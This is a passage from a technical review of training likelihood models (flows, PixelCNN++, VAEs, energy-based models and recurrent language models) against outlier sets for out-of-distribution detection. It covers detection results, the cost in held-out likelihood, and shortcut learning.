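Kirichenko and colleagues write that CIFAR-10 "consistently" ended up with the higher likelihood. This is fair as a statement about average rankings, since every AUROC after fine-tuning is above 50%, but a detector can rank images better on average and still be unusable. At the tests' ratio of one outlier to five CIFAR-10 images, with 1,000 house numbers and 5,000 photographs, a detector that caught 950 of the house numbers would also flag 4,345 of the photographs. Only 18% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 17% if it flagged everything.

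SVHN's AUROC could rise by 60 points without fixing this because the remaining errors are concentrated in a few images. Most SVHN images now have lower likelihoods than most CIFAR-10 images, but the 5% of SVHN images with the highest likelihoods still score above 87% of CIFAR-10.

An image classifier did far better with the same outlier set. Hendrycks and colleagues' fine-tuned CIFAR-10 classifier had a false-alarm rate that averaged 9.5% over the same eight kinds of outlier and was only 4.8% on SVHN. The comparison with the PixelCNN++ isn't equal, because only the classifier had class labels to learn from. Still, a developer who has labels and only needs a detector would have little reason to choose the density model.

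Rademacher noise was the hardest synthetic test. Each of its values is either the minimum or the maximum, with equal probability, so it carries only one bit of information per value. Likelihood models typically use about three bits per value to encode a CIFAR-10 photograph. A model can therefore give Rademacher noise a fairly high likelihood if it puts enough probability on the two extreme values. Gaussian noise takes many values and is much harder to predict. Tiny Images is unlikely to contain anything like Rademacher noise, so fine-tuning on it gave the model little direct training to assign such noise a low likelihood.

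### Language models on newspaper text

For text, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a word-level and a character-level recurrent network on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. They then fine-tuned both for five epochs with WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the outlier set. The added loss pushed the models towards uniform predictions on the Wikipedia text.

The detectors scored passages of 70 words or 150 characters by their average bits per word or character. The models' memory was reset before each passage, because carrying it over would have made detection much easier. The table gives AUROC percentages.

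| Test outliers | Words, before | Words, after | Characters, before | Characters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! Answers | 81.4 | 98.0 | 82.1 | 89.6 |
| Email | 78.1 | 99.6 | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| Newsgroups | 77.8 | 99.5 | 75.2 | 85.0 |
| Product reviews | 88.0 | 98.9 | 80.8 | 89.0 |
| Weblogs | 80.7 | 99.9 | 68.9 | 79.2 |
| Mean | 81.2 | 99.2 | 77.5 | 86.3 |

Unlike the image models, the language models ranked the outliers mostly correctly even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then cut the word-level model's false-alarm rate, at the threshold that catches 90% of outliers, from 48.5% to about 1%.

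The character-level model was still a poor detector at that threshold. Its false-alarm rate was 99.0% before fine-tuning and afterwards ranged from 50% for Yahoo! Answers to 100% for weblogs. (The paper gives a mean of 89.4%, but the five values average 82.9%.) At 100%, the model assigned about a tenth of the weblog passages a higher likelihood than practically any newspaper passage. Hendrycks and colleagues don't explain this, but repetitive strings such as rows of dashes could be responsible, since they are very easy for a character-level model to predict.

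All five kinds of test outlier came from one corpus, the English Web Treebank. They differ in purpose, but all are web or email text that the same project collected and formatted, so good results on all five are weaker evidence than good results on five unrelated collections would be. Hendrycks and colleagues left out their other text datasets because those contain separate examples instead of continuous text.

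Formatting may also have helped the word-level model. The usual language-modelling version of the Penn Treebank has no capital letters, very little punctuation, and a placeholder instead of numbers. For the character-level model, Hendrycks and colleagues converted WikiText-2 to lower case and removed characters that the Penn Treebank lacks, but they describe no such step for the word-level model. If WikiText-2 and the web text both kept their punctuation, the model could have learned to detect punctuation instead of unfamiliar prose. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that networks may pick up such easy cues, and report that making the outlier text more like the in-distribution text improved detection.

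### Variational autoencoders and the choice of pixel distribution

The observation model of a variational autoencoder, the distribution its decoder uses for pixel values given the hidden variable $z$, can determine whether it ranks some outliers correctly. Csiszárik and colleagues compared two common choices on FashionMNIST against MNIST, without outlier training. The AUROC was 46% with a Bernoulli observation model and 98% with a Gaussian one.

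The Bernoulli formula suggests why. It treats a pixel's brightness $x$, between 0 and 1, as if it were the outcome of a coin toss, and scores a prediction $m$ by

$$x \log m + (1-x)\log(1-m).$$

Even a perfect prediction, $m = x$, gives zero loss only for a pure black or pure white pixel. A perfectly predicted mid-grey pixel still adds one bit. Handwritten digits are almost entirely black and white, while pictures of clothing contain many greys, so the digits have an advantage unrelated to how closely they resemble the training data. With a fixed-variance Gaussian, the loss depends only on the reconstruction error, which is large for digits when the decoder was trained on clothing.

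Changing the observation model did not help with colour images. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 59% with a Bernoulli model, 25% with a Gaussian one, and 19% with a Gaussian adapted to discrete pixel values. SVHN's images of house numbers are smooth and probably easy to reconstruct, so penalising only the reconstruction error would still favour them.

### Real outliers and self-generated ones

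Csiszárik and colleagues then added their loss, which moves outliers to a separate region of the latent space. They took the training outliers either from a real dataset or from the autoencoder's own output. The test outliers always came from a dataset not used in training. The table shows some of their results as AUROC percentages, using the lower bound on the likelihood. "Letters" are handwritten letters, and the only colour datasets in the study were CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet.

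| Training data | Test outliers | Real outlier set | Observation model | No outliers | Real outliers | Self-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | ImageNet | Bernoulli | 59 | 90 | 81 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | ImageNet | Gaussian | 25 | 93 | 84 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | Letters | Bernoulli | 46 | 100 | 70 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | Letters | Gaussian | 98 | 100 | 80 |
| MNIST | Letters | FashionMNIST | Gaussian | 78 | 93 | 79 |
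| Letters | FashionMNIST | MNIST | Gaussian | 80 | 76 | 93 |
| Letters | MNIST | FashionMNIST | Bernoulli | 58 | 58 | 73 |
| Letters | MNIST | FashionMNIST | Gaussian | 67 | 58 | 65 |

Real outliers worked very well when they resembled the test outliers. A model of clothing trained against handwritten letters detected handwritten digits perfectly. But training against clothing did not help a model of letters detect digits. Csiszárik and colleagues suggest that an outlier set needs to "wedge in between" the in-distribution data and the test outliers. Clothing looks very different from both letters and digits, so a model can learn to reject it without learning any feature that separates letters from digits.

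After training on real outliers, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was the same whether the researchers scored images with the whole bound or only its KL term. This suggests that the encoder did nearly all of the detection, which is unsurprising given the large shift between the two priors.

Self-generated outliers need no outside data, but if the generator were perfect, its images would follow the in-distribution density exactly, and the model would learn to reject its own training data. Csiszárik and colleagues reply that real generators are imperfect, and that even if the final generator were perfect, images from early in training could still steer the model in a useful direction.

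The results partly support using self-generated outliers. They raised the Gaussian model's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 25% to 84%, and helped the Bernoulli model separate letters from digits better than clothing images did. They were less reliable on FashionMNIST against MNIST, where the Gaussian model's AUROC fell from 98% to 80%, and the Bernoulli model's was 70% with a standard deviation of 13 points over five runs. The generator also had to train adversarially against the encoder, because reusing the autoencoder's images had failed in some preliminary tests.

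Training against noise made little difference. With FashionMNIST as the in-distribution data, MNIST as the test outliers and a Bernoulli model, training against random pixels gave an AUROC of 47% and training against noisy copies of the clothing images gave 44%, compared with a baseline of 46%. A network can learn to recognise noise without learning what clothing looks like.

### A few known outliers

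The loss used by Csiszárik and colleagues directly lowers only a lower bound on the likelihood. Daniel, Kurutach and Tamar (2019), in *Deep Variational Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, instead minimised an upper bound on the likelihood of outliers. They call the result a max-min likelihood VAE. In principle, lowering an upper bound far enough must lower the likelihood too.

In practice, they got better and more stable results by letting the outlier term update only the encoder. As with the negative prior, such updates cannot lower the true likelihood directly. With the decoder fixed, the exact upper bound is lowest when the encoder gives the correct distribution of $z$ for the image. At that point the bound equals the log-likelihood, so minimizing it does not push outliers anywhere else. Any separation this term produces therefore probably comes from estimating the bound with a few samples,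 which can miss the rare values that make it large.

Daniel and colleagues also tried a dual-prior VAE, which gives outliers their own Gaussian in the latent space, much like the negative prior. They tested both models in a setting where the developer has a few outliers of one kind. One CIFAR-10 class was normal, a small sample from another class served as the outlier set, and all nine classes except the normal one were test outliers. They ran all 90 combinations, using an ensemble of five VAEs for each. The table gives mean AUROC percentages, including those of an ordinary classifier trained on the same data.

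| Outliers as a share of training data | Classifier | Max-min VAE | Dual-prior VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52.7 | 52.7 |
| 1% | 55.6 | 73.7 | 74.5 |
| 5% | 63.5 | 79.3 | 79.1 |
| 10% | 67.7 | 80.8 | 81.1 |
| 20% | 80.5 | 82.6 | 82.8 |

Two quite different losses gave almost the same results. The VAEs outperformed the classifier most when outliers were scarce, as the flow did in the patrol-robot experiment.

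The benefit extended to classes that were absent from the outlier set. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of test images per class, so each AUROC is an average over nine outlier classes, one of which the model had trained on. With 1% outliers, even if the max-min VAE detected that class perfectly, its AUROC on the other eight must have averaged at least $(9 \times 73.7 - 100)/8 \approx 70.4\%$. However, this is transfer within a single collection of photographs, in which the same researchers selected, cropped and shrank the images of every class, even those as different as cats and trucks.

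The gain was also much smaller where the ordinary VAE already worked. With 1% outliers, the max-min VAE's score rose from 94.2% to 97.3% on MNIST digits and from 90.8% to 91.2% on FashionMNIST. On photographs of cats and dogs, where the training and test outliers were the same kind of animal, its score rose from 50.7% to 59.4% with 1% outliers and to 73.3% with 20%. An earlier method that learns to recognise rotations and other geometric changes scored 88.8% on this task without training on any outliers.

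### Energy-based models

Energy-based models seem well suited to negative training because ordinary maximum likelihood training already uses negative examples. Each step lowers the energy of training data and raises the energy of samples drawn from the model. A common approximation, contrastive divergence, produces those samples by starting from some input and repeatedly moving it towards lower energy while adding noise.

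These built-in negatives do not solve the problem. In *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) trained energy-based models in three ways on images and tabular data, without an outlier set. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct at different thresholds. Compared with normalizing flows, the three methods scored 11.9% better, 4.3% better and 4.3% worse on average. Training on features from a classifier instead of raw pixels improved the detection of natural images by 54%. Energy-based models therefore seem to rely on low-level features, as flows do.

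Results from training with outside outliers come mainly from classifiers whose outputs are used as energies. A table in *Learning Energy-based Model via Dual-MCMC Teaching* (2023) includes one such detector, labelled "OOD EBM", before and after fine-tuning. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, its AUROC rose from 91% to 99% on SVHN, from 87% to 94% on CIFAR-100, and from 78% to 100% on CelebA. The detector appears to be the energy-margin method of Liu and colleagues, which fine-tunes on an outlier set, although the table does not describe the fine-tuning data. The paper's own energy-based model, trained without labels or outliers, scored 94%, 64% and 85% on the same three datasets. The gap between it and the fine-tuned detector is largest on CIFAR-100, where class labels probably help most, so it can't be attributed to the outliers alone.

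*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) makes artificial outliers by applying simple transformations to the in-distribution images, instead of using outside data. These outliers are meant to lie between familiar and unfamiliar data, so that training creates an energy barrier between the two.

### Diffusion models and recent work on text

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from data and can provide a bound on the likelihood. The diffusion papers found for this report use these models for detection without training them against outliers. For example, *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (2024) trains a diffusion model only on in-distribution data. The method adds noise to an input and measures how much the direction of the model's correction differs from the direction of the noise.

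*GOOD* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate outliers and trains a separate detector on them. The diffusion model does not learn to give those outliers a low likelihood. Such training should be possible, for instance by increasing the denoising error on outliers up to a limit, but I found no test of it.

Work on text has also moved away from the 2018 experiment. Much of it now tries to distinguish machine-written text from human writing, and many of its likelihood detectors use a language model without retraining it. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) describes one of these, DetectGPT, which makes small changes to a passage and measures how its log-likelihood changes. Machine-written text tends to lie near a local peak in log-likelihood, so most changes make it less likely. The method depends on the choice of language model, and paraphrasing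 can defeat likelihood detectors.

Researchers have trained other kinds of text detector with outliers. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) treats machine-written text as in-distribution, because it is more uniform, and human writing as outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write artificial outliers for text-classification tasks such as detecting toxic comments. Neither paper tests whether lowering a language model's likelihood on outlier text helps it recognise other unfamiliar text.

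Transfer also remains a problem for machine-text detectors. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) reports that the detector ImBD did well when the training and test text came from the same sources, but its AUROC fell below 80% on an outside benchmark with different human texts and language models.

I found no study that repeats Hendrycks and colleagues' experiment with a large modern language model. The evidence for their near-perfect word-level result is therefore limited to small recurrent networks, one outlier set and one test corpus.

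### Why Tiny Images transferred better than a single dataset

Fine-tuning a PixelCNN++ against Tiny Images for two epochs improved its ranking of all five real test datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP from scratch for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 against one other dataset, and it gave a third dataset about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. Besides training length, the two studies differed in their models, losses and outlier sets.

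The type of model is probably not the main reason, since flows can transfer about as well as autoregressive models when the loss and the source of outliers are the same. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained a Glow with the same margin loss as the PixelCNN++ and a sample of the same web images, and its AUROC came within nine points of the PixelCNN++'s on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and LSUN.

The loss is harder to rule out as a cause. Kirichenko and colleagues' threshold was far lower than the point where the margin loss stops, and lowering the outliers' likelihoods for longer may have encouraged the RealNVP to rely on features peculiar to one outlier dataset. Long training could make this worse, as it seems to have done for the Glow.

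The best evidence that the choice of outlier set matters comes from variational autoencoders. Csiszárik and colleagues trained models on FashionMNIST, tested whether they could detect MNIST as out-of-distribution, and changed only the training outliers. Random pixels gave an AUROC of 47%, while handwritten letters and cursive Japanese characters each gave 100%. Both successful sets were narrow, but they contained handwritten characters, as MNIST does. An outlier set may therefore not need to be broad if it resembles the test outliers. When the test outliers are unknown, a broad collection such as Tiny Images is more likely to contain something similar to them.

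This explanation fits the small gain on Rademacher noise better than the 60-point gain on SVHN, because few web images look like tightly cropped house numbers. Training Kirichenko and colleagues' RealNVP against Tiny Images with its original loss, or the PixelCNN++ against CelebA alone, would test the explanation more directly, but neither study did this.

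## What does the training cost in held-out likelihood?

Negative training can improve detection, but it also changes the density a model assigns to in-distribution data. This matters to anyone who wants to use the same model for something else, such as compressing data or generating samples. The average log-likelihood of new in-distribution data is highest when the model equals the true density $p$. If the model learns some other density $p_\theta$, the average falls by

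$$\mathbb{E}_p[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_p[\log p_\theta] = KL(p \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

A network trained by ordinary maximum likelihood doesn't reach $p$ either, so the measurable drop in held-out log-likelihood is the divergence from $p$ after negative training minus the divergence before it. This drop could be negative if the outliers happened to improve the network's fit. A perfect network would start from $p$, so negative training couldn't improve its likelihood. Under the plain difference loss it would learn the positive difference density, and its expected log-likelihood would fall by the KL divergence from $p$ to that density.

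### A four-outcome example

Suppose four inputs are possible, with in-distribution probabilities $p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0)$ and outlier-set probabilities $q = (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4)$. We can calculate the drop in held-out likelihood at a weight of $\lambda = 0.25$ in three steps.

1. Subtracting gives $p - 0.25q = (0.575, 0.25, 0.025, -0.1)$.
2. Setting the negative value to zero and dividing by the total, 0.85, gives about $(0.676, 0.294, 0.029, 0)$.
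3. The KL divergence from $p$ to this is $0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.676} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.294} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.029} \approx -0.072 + 0.006 + 0.122 = 0.056$ nats.

The drop in held-out likelihood comes from the third outcome. It makes up a tenth of the in-distribution data but is three times as common among the outliers, so the subtraction removes most of its probability. The first outcome gains probability, which offsets part of the drop.

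| Weight $\lambda$ | Learned probabilities | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100, 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.628, 0.298, 0.074, 0 | 0.005 |
| 0.25 | 0.676, 0.294, 0.029, 0 | 0.056 |
| 0.3 | 0.695, 0.293, 0.012, 0 | 0.130 |
| 0.33 | 0.707, 0.292, 0.001, 0 | 0.348 |
| 1/3 | 0.708, 0.292, 0, 0 | Infinite |

At a weight of 1/3, the model gives the third outcome zero probability, although one in ten held-out inputs will be that outcome. The average held-out log-likelihood is therefore minus infinity, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

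As long as the subtraction leaves every in-distribution input some density, the cost is

$$\log C - \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\log\!\left(1 - \lambda \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right)\right],$$

where $C$ is the total left after subtraction. For small weights this is approximately $\tfrac12 \lambda^2$ times the variance of $q/p$ over the in-distribution data, so doubling a small weight roughly quadruples the cost. The cost therefore depends on the weight and on how much the two distributions overlap. If they don't overlap at all, $q/p$ is zero for every in-distribution input, $C$ is one, and a perfect network pays nothing at any weight.

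In this example, held-out likelihood falls without any improvement in detection. Ranking the four outcomes by $p$ gives an AUROC of 86.5%, counting ties as half, and the subtraction keeps the same order at every weight below 1/3. At 1/3, the third and fourth outcomes tie at zero, and the AUROC drops to 84.5%. Negative training can help only if the model's existing ranking is wrong, as it is for a flow that assigns higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to photographs.

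### Infinite costs and floors

When the outlier set is broad, the ideal model's drop in held-out log-likelihood is often infinite. In the earlier example with two Gaussians, the outlier distribution has wider tails, so the ideal model assigns zero density to some in-distribution data at every positive weight.

A threshold on the outliers' log-likelihood keeps the drop in held-out log-likelihood finite, and a lower threshold allows a larger drop. In the four-outcome example with a weight of 1/3, a threshold at a probability of 0.001 leaves the third outcome with that probability and limits the drop to 0.37 nats. Each tenfold reduction in that probability adds 0.23 nats, because a tenth of the held-out data has the third outcome.

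The same arithmetic applies to the very low likelihood threshold that Kirichenko and colleagues used for colour images, about 47 bits per dimension. A typical CIFAR-10 photograph scores about 3.4. If training pushed one held-out photograph in a thousand down to the threshold and left the rest unchanged, the average would worsen by about 0.04 bits per dimension.

### Why overlap alone may not show up on images

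Losses from partial overlap are hard to see in bits per dimension, because that measure divides an image's total loss by its number of values, which is 3,072 for a small colour image. Halving an image's density lowers its log-likelihood by 0.69 nats, or 0.0003 bits per dimension. The density of a typical image would have to fall by a factor of more than a billion to worsen the average by 0.01 bits per dimension, about the smallest difference that papers report.

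The gain from moving probability off outliers is just as small. If an ordinary flow had placed half of its total probability on outliers, moving that half to in-distribution images would improve their score by only 0.0003 bits per dimension.

A visible loss spread over most held-out images would therefore suggest that the network is the cause, rather than the ideal target. A flow uses the same parameters for both kinds of data, so changes that lower the likelihood of outliers can make its predictions for ordinary photographs less accurate. The subtraction would better explain a loss concentrated in a few images, since those images may resemble the outliers. The average alone can't distinguish these cases.

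Schirrmeister and colleagues provide a reference point for judging the size of such losses. They evaluated three Glow models, all trained by ordinary maximum likelihood, on held-out data. One of these, the general model, was trained only on 80 Million Tiny Images.

| Held-out data | General model | Trained from scratch on this dataset | General model fine-tuned on this dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
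| SVHN | 2.34 | 2.07 | 2.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.41 | 3.40 | 3.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.43 | 3.43 | 3.39 |

Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 improved the general model by only 0.05 bits per dimension, or about 106 nats per image. An outlier loss that worsened the model by 0.05 bits per dimension would therefore cancel the entire gain in average likelihood. The same drop would matter less on SVHN, where fine-tuning improved the model by 0.28.

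### The missing before-and-after figures

Hendrycks and colleagues don't report how negative training changed held-out likelihood in their main image experiments. They used bits per pixel as the detection score of their PixelCNN++, so they must have calculated it for every CIFAR-10 test image, but they published only AUROC, false-alarm rates and a related detection measure. They don't report the change in likelihood for their language models either.

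The AUROC and the false-alarm rate depend only on the order of the scores, so they don't measure how much fine-tuning changed the held-out likelihood. Both would be exactly the same if fine-tuning had worsened the score of every photograph and every outlier by one bit per dimension.

The histograms that Kirichenko and colleagues plotted for their six negatively trained RealNVPs are a weak test of how much the training lowers held-out likelihood. A drop of 0.1 bits per dimension would be large for a density model, but it lowers a colour image's log-likelihood by only about 213 nats. That drop would be hard to see on any plot wide enough to include outliers near the threshold of −100,000.

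Schirrmeister and colleagues don't report bits per dimension for models trained with the outlier loss. Averaging their detection scores wouldn't give the standard figure, because bits per dimension is normally computed on images with random noise added to each pixel. They left that noise out when scoring images for detection because this worked slightly better.

Their procedure also shows how a few images can dominate the average. When a trained network gave an image a log-likelihood of minus infinity, they replaced it with −3,000,000, or about 1,400 bits per dimension, before computing the AUROC. One such value among the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would worsen the average by 0.14 bits per dimension but change the AUROC by at most 0.01 percentage points. Reporting the median likelihood and the share of images at the floor would reveal such cases.

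All three groups released code, so others could retrain the models to get the missing numbers. Schirrmeister and colleagues' Glow and PixelCNN++ runs each took two to eight days on a single graphics processor.

The main contrastive flow of Schmier and colleagues assigns densities to 128 features from a pretrained network, so its likelihood isn't comparable with bits per dimension on pixels. A drop in that likelihood would mean a worse fit to the features, but it wouldn't measure how well the flow fits images.

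### Before and after in a variational autoencoder

Csiszárik and colleagues trained variational autoencoders on FashionMNIST and reported the bound on the likelihood before and after training against outliers. They measured it on held-out clothing images and on MNIST digits, the test outliers, and averaged the results over five runs with a Bernoulli observation model.

| Training outliers | Clothing, bits per dimension | Digits, bits per dimension | AUROC, % |
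|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.45 | 46 |
| Random pixels | 0.44 | 0.46 | 47 |
| Cursive Japanese characters | 0.44 | 1.63 | 100 |
| Handwritten letters | 0.44 | 2.09 | 100 |
| Self-generated images | 0.68 | About $10^{18}$ | 70 |

With real characters as the outlier set, the digits became less likely by more than 900 bits per image, and the rounded score for clothing didn't change. Rounding could hide a difference of up to 0.01 bits per dimension, or about 8 bits per image, so any drop in the likelihood of clothing was very small compared with the drop for digits.

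The theory predicts this for two distributions that hardly overlap, but the loss probably helped too, because it acts on the encoder and leaves the decoder free to keep modelling clothing. In one variation, Csiszárik and colleagues also trained the decoder to reconstruct the letters. When they gave this extra task full weight, the score for clothing worsened by about 0.01, to 0.45. Detection remained almost perfect, although the score for digits fell to 0.86.

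A flow has no comparable way to separate the two tasks, since its likelihood comes from the same invertible network for every input. The result is therefore only weak evidence that flows could avoid a drop in held-out likelihood. It is also limited to small greyscale images, and the bits per dimension come from a lower bound under a Bernoulli model. Csiszárik and colleagues warn against comparing these values with the usual figures for pixels with 256 levels.

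Training against self-generated outliers reduced held-out likelihood much more. The score for clothing worsened by 0.24 bits per dimension, or about 188 bits per image, with a standard deviation of 0.13 between runs. The overlap between generated images and the training data is an obvious possible cause, but this version also trained the decoder adversarially against the encoder, which could have harmed the fit by itself. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

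The digits' average in that row, $10^{18}$ bits per dimension, again overstates how well the scores separate digits from clothing. The AUROC was only 70%, so extreme values in some images or runs must have dominated the average while many digits still scored about as well as clothing.

### Classification error as a comparison

There is more evidence for classifiers, whose performance on their main task is easier to check after exposure to outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers, its error rate rose from 5.16% to 5.27%, or 11 more misclassified images in a test set of 10,000. Training with outliers from the start lowered the error rate to 4.26%.

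The increase after fine-tuning is small partly because the weight on the outlier loss was chosen to have a negligible effect on classification accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that a useful weight existed that did little harm, but not that outlier exposure is harmless at every weight.

The comparison also has limited relevance to likelihood models. A classifier's class probabilities add up to one separately for each image, so making its predictions uniform on an outlier can affect its predictions on a photograph of a dog only through the shared network. A likelihood model must divide a total probability of one among all possible images, and a larger $\lambda$ can reduce the photograph's density even if the network is perfect.

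### Better likelihood and better detection are different goals

A loss in held-out likelihood doesn't necessarily make a model a worse detector. For example, Schirrmeister and colleagues trained a fully connected Glow on FashionMNIST without outliers. It fit the clothing images much worse than their convolutional Glow did, but it detected MNIST far better.

The fully connected network also had 8 steps at each scale instead of 32, and Schirrmeister and colleagues left some of its layers at their random starting values to keep training stable. They built it to study the effect of architecture and did not try to reach the best likelihood. Their explanation is that it relied less on local patterns common to both datasets. When they trained one fully connected Glow on clothing and another on digits, the two models' likelihoods had a rank correlation of −0.2, compared with 0.85 for convolutional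 Glows.

Poor likelihood doesn't by itself make detection good, though. Csiszárik and colleagues increased the number of latent coordinates in their ordinary FashionMNIST autoencoder from 10 to 500. The score for held-out clothing worsened from 0.44 to 0.48 bits per dimension, and the AUROC against digits fell from 46% to 34%.

The ranking can also improve without an obvious drop in held-out likelihood. Kirichenko and colleagues put a bottleneck in the networks inside a RealNVP's coupling layers, forcing information through as few as 10 numbers. This made it harder for the flow to predict pixels by copying local detail. On FashionMNIST, they report that narrower bottlenecks lowered the likelihood of digits while the likelihood of clothing stayed the same. The evidence is again a set of histograms, so a small drop for clothing could have gone unnoticed. With CelebA as the in-distribution data,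 the bottleneck helped less, and SVHN still had a slightly higher likelihood than the faces.

Detection depends on which in-distribution inputs lose likelihood. If every input loses the same amount, a developer can move the threshold and get the same detector. If only a few inputs that resemble the outliers lose likelihood, those inputs become false alarms. The same problem can affect ordinary inputs that have changed slightly since training.

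### The reversed term in language models

Some language-model training lowers the likelihood of chosen text for purposes other than outlier detection. Gradient-ascent unlearning does this to try to make a trained model forget the text. Used alone, it has no term that protects predictions on other text, so its objective can keep improving while the model gets worse at everything else. Adding a likelihood term for text the model should retain makes the objective the plain difference between the two terms, which still has no maximum.

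Bounded alternatives limit how far training pushes likelihood down. Negative preference optimization, another unlearning method, has the same form as the sigmoid loss of Schirrmeister and colleagues, with the original language model as the reference. The training signal weakens once a passage is much less likely than it was under the original model.

Unlikelihood training discourages unwanted tokens, such as repetitions, by adding $-\lambda \log(1-u)$ to the loss for a token with probability $u$. Its weight on the token's log-likelihood is $\lambda u/(1-u)$, which shrinks as the token becomes rarer. In the four-outcome example, this term with $\lambda = 1/3$ gives probabilities of about $(0.604, 0.298, 0.098, 0)$. Held-out log-likelihood drops by only about 0.00004 nats, whereas the drop with the plain difference was infinite. But the third outcome's probability hardly changes, so the term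 preserves the fit mainly because it has little effect. It would be useless for whole photographs, because a photograph's probability is around $2^{-10{,}000}$, which makes the weight practically zero from the start.

### Effects on generated samples

Negative training should also change what a model generates. In the four-outcome example, the third outcome makes up 10% of samples from $p$, but only 3% of samples from the model trained with a weight of 0.25, and none at a weight of 1/3. Omitting an outcome greatly lowers held-out likelihood, but someone looking through a few dozen generated images might not notice that one rare kind was missing.

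Csiszárik and colleagues compared samples from their autoencoders before and after adding the outlier loss, and judged that the models could still generate images. They checked the samples by eye and did not measure quality or variety numerically. The models they checked included those trained with self-generated outliers, whose likelihood bound on clothing images was about 55% worse in bits per dimension, so samples can evidently look acceptable even when the likelihood has worsened.

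There is even less evidence for flows. Kirichenko and colleagues show samples from their ordinary flows and from those with altered architectures, but not from the six trained against outliers. Schmier and colleagues chose to model features partly because detection doesn't require generating new images.

A developer who needs both a detector and an accurate density model can keep the original model and fine-tune a copy for detection, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with their classifiers. The original's held-out likelihood then stays the same, but the developer has to store two models and run both whenever an application needs both outputs.

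## When does a detector learn only the outlier set it was shown?

Training against outliers teaches a model to distinguish two collections of data, and the model can use any difference between them to lower its loss. The developer wants it to learn what makes the in-distribution data distinctive, but the collections may also differ in resolution, compression, text formatting or noise. If the model relies on one of these differences instead, researchers call that difference a shortcut. The detector may then miss new outliers that don't differ from the in-distribution data in the same way.

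Most experiments on this problem used classifiers trained to give uniform class probabilities on outliers. The detector then flags any input whose top class probability is low.

### How an easy cue crowds out a useful one

Suppose a linear detector takes a weighted sum of two cues, one for an input's format and one for its content. Both cues are 0 for in-distribution inputs. For the training outliers, the format cue is 10 and the content cue is 1, because the network's early layers respond much more strongly to format. Training starts with both weights at zero and uses the standard binary classification loss.

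1. Each gradient step changes the weights in proportion to the cues, so the format weight grows ten times as fast as the content weight.
2. When the weights reach 1 and 0.1, a training outlier scores $10 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.1 = 10.1$ above an in-distribution input. The two training sets are now easy to separate, and the gradient has almost vanished.
3. A new outlier with unfamiliar content but an ordinary format scores only 0.1 above an in-distribution input.
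4. An in-distribution input whose format is off by 0.1, or 1% of the gap between the training sets, gets the same score.

The detector has learned something about content, but slight variations in format affect its score more. A margin or threshold doesn't prevent this, because the loss stops pushing outliers away once they are far enough, whichever cue the detector used to separate them.

More data from the same two collections wouldn't help either. If every training outlier has one format and every in-distribution input has another, an outlier with unfamiliar content in the in-distribution format has zero density under both distributions. The best possible score for outliers that resemble the outlier set is the ratio of the two densities, but for this input the ratio is zero divided by zero, so the training data don't constrain how the detector scores it.

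### Colour, noise and formatting

*PANDA* (Reiss, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) describes a likely case of a colour shortcut. It adapts a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs to one class of normal images, and uses the other classes of the same dataset as test outliers. One version trained only on normal images. The other trained the network as a binary classifier, with 80 Million Tiny Images as the outlier set. The table gives mean AUROC percentages.

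| Dataset | Normal images only | With Tiny Images as outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2 | 98.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.1 | 97.3 |
| FashionMNIST | 95.6 | 91.8 |
| Cats and dogs | 97.3 | 94.5 |

FashionMNIST's normal and anomalous classes are both greyscale, while web images are mostly in colour. Reiss and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to classify by colour alone, which can't separate a shirt from a shoe. They did not test this, which they could have done by converting the outliers to greyscale. Colour can't explain the drop on cats and dogs, which they attribute to those photographs differing from Tiny Images. The two versions also used different losses and scores, so the outlier set may not account for the whole difference.

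A classifier can also use noise as a shortcut. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. Unprocessed outlier text may have offered a similar shortcut, since it also produced weaker detectors. Hendrycks and colleagues give no figures for either comparison.

More realistic synthetic outliers helped somewhat. In an earlier method by Lee and colleagues, a generative network produces images near the classifier's decision boundary while the classifier trains. Using that method's code, Hendrycks and colleagues measured a mean AUROC of 88.1% on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary classifier and 89.6% for one trained with generated outliers. Fine-tuning the second classifier on Tiny Images raised its mean AUROC to 97.2%. Lee and colleagues had tuned their method separately for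 each kind of test outlier, but this comparison used the default settings throughout. It may therefore understate how much generated outliers help when the developer knows which kind of outlier to expect.

### Variety matters more than size

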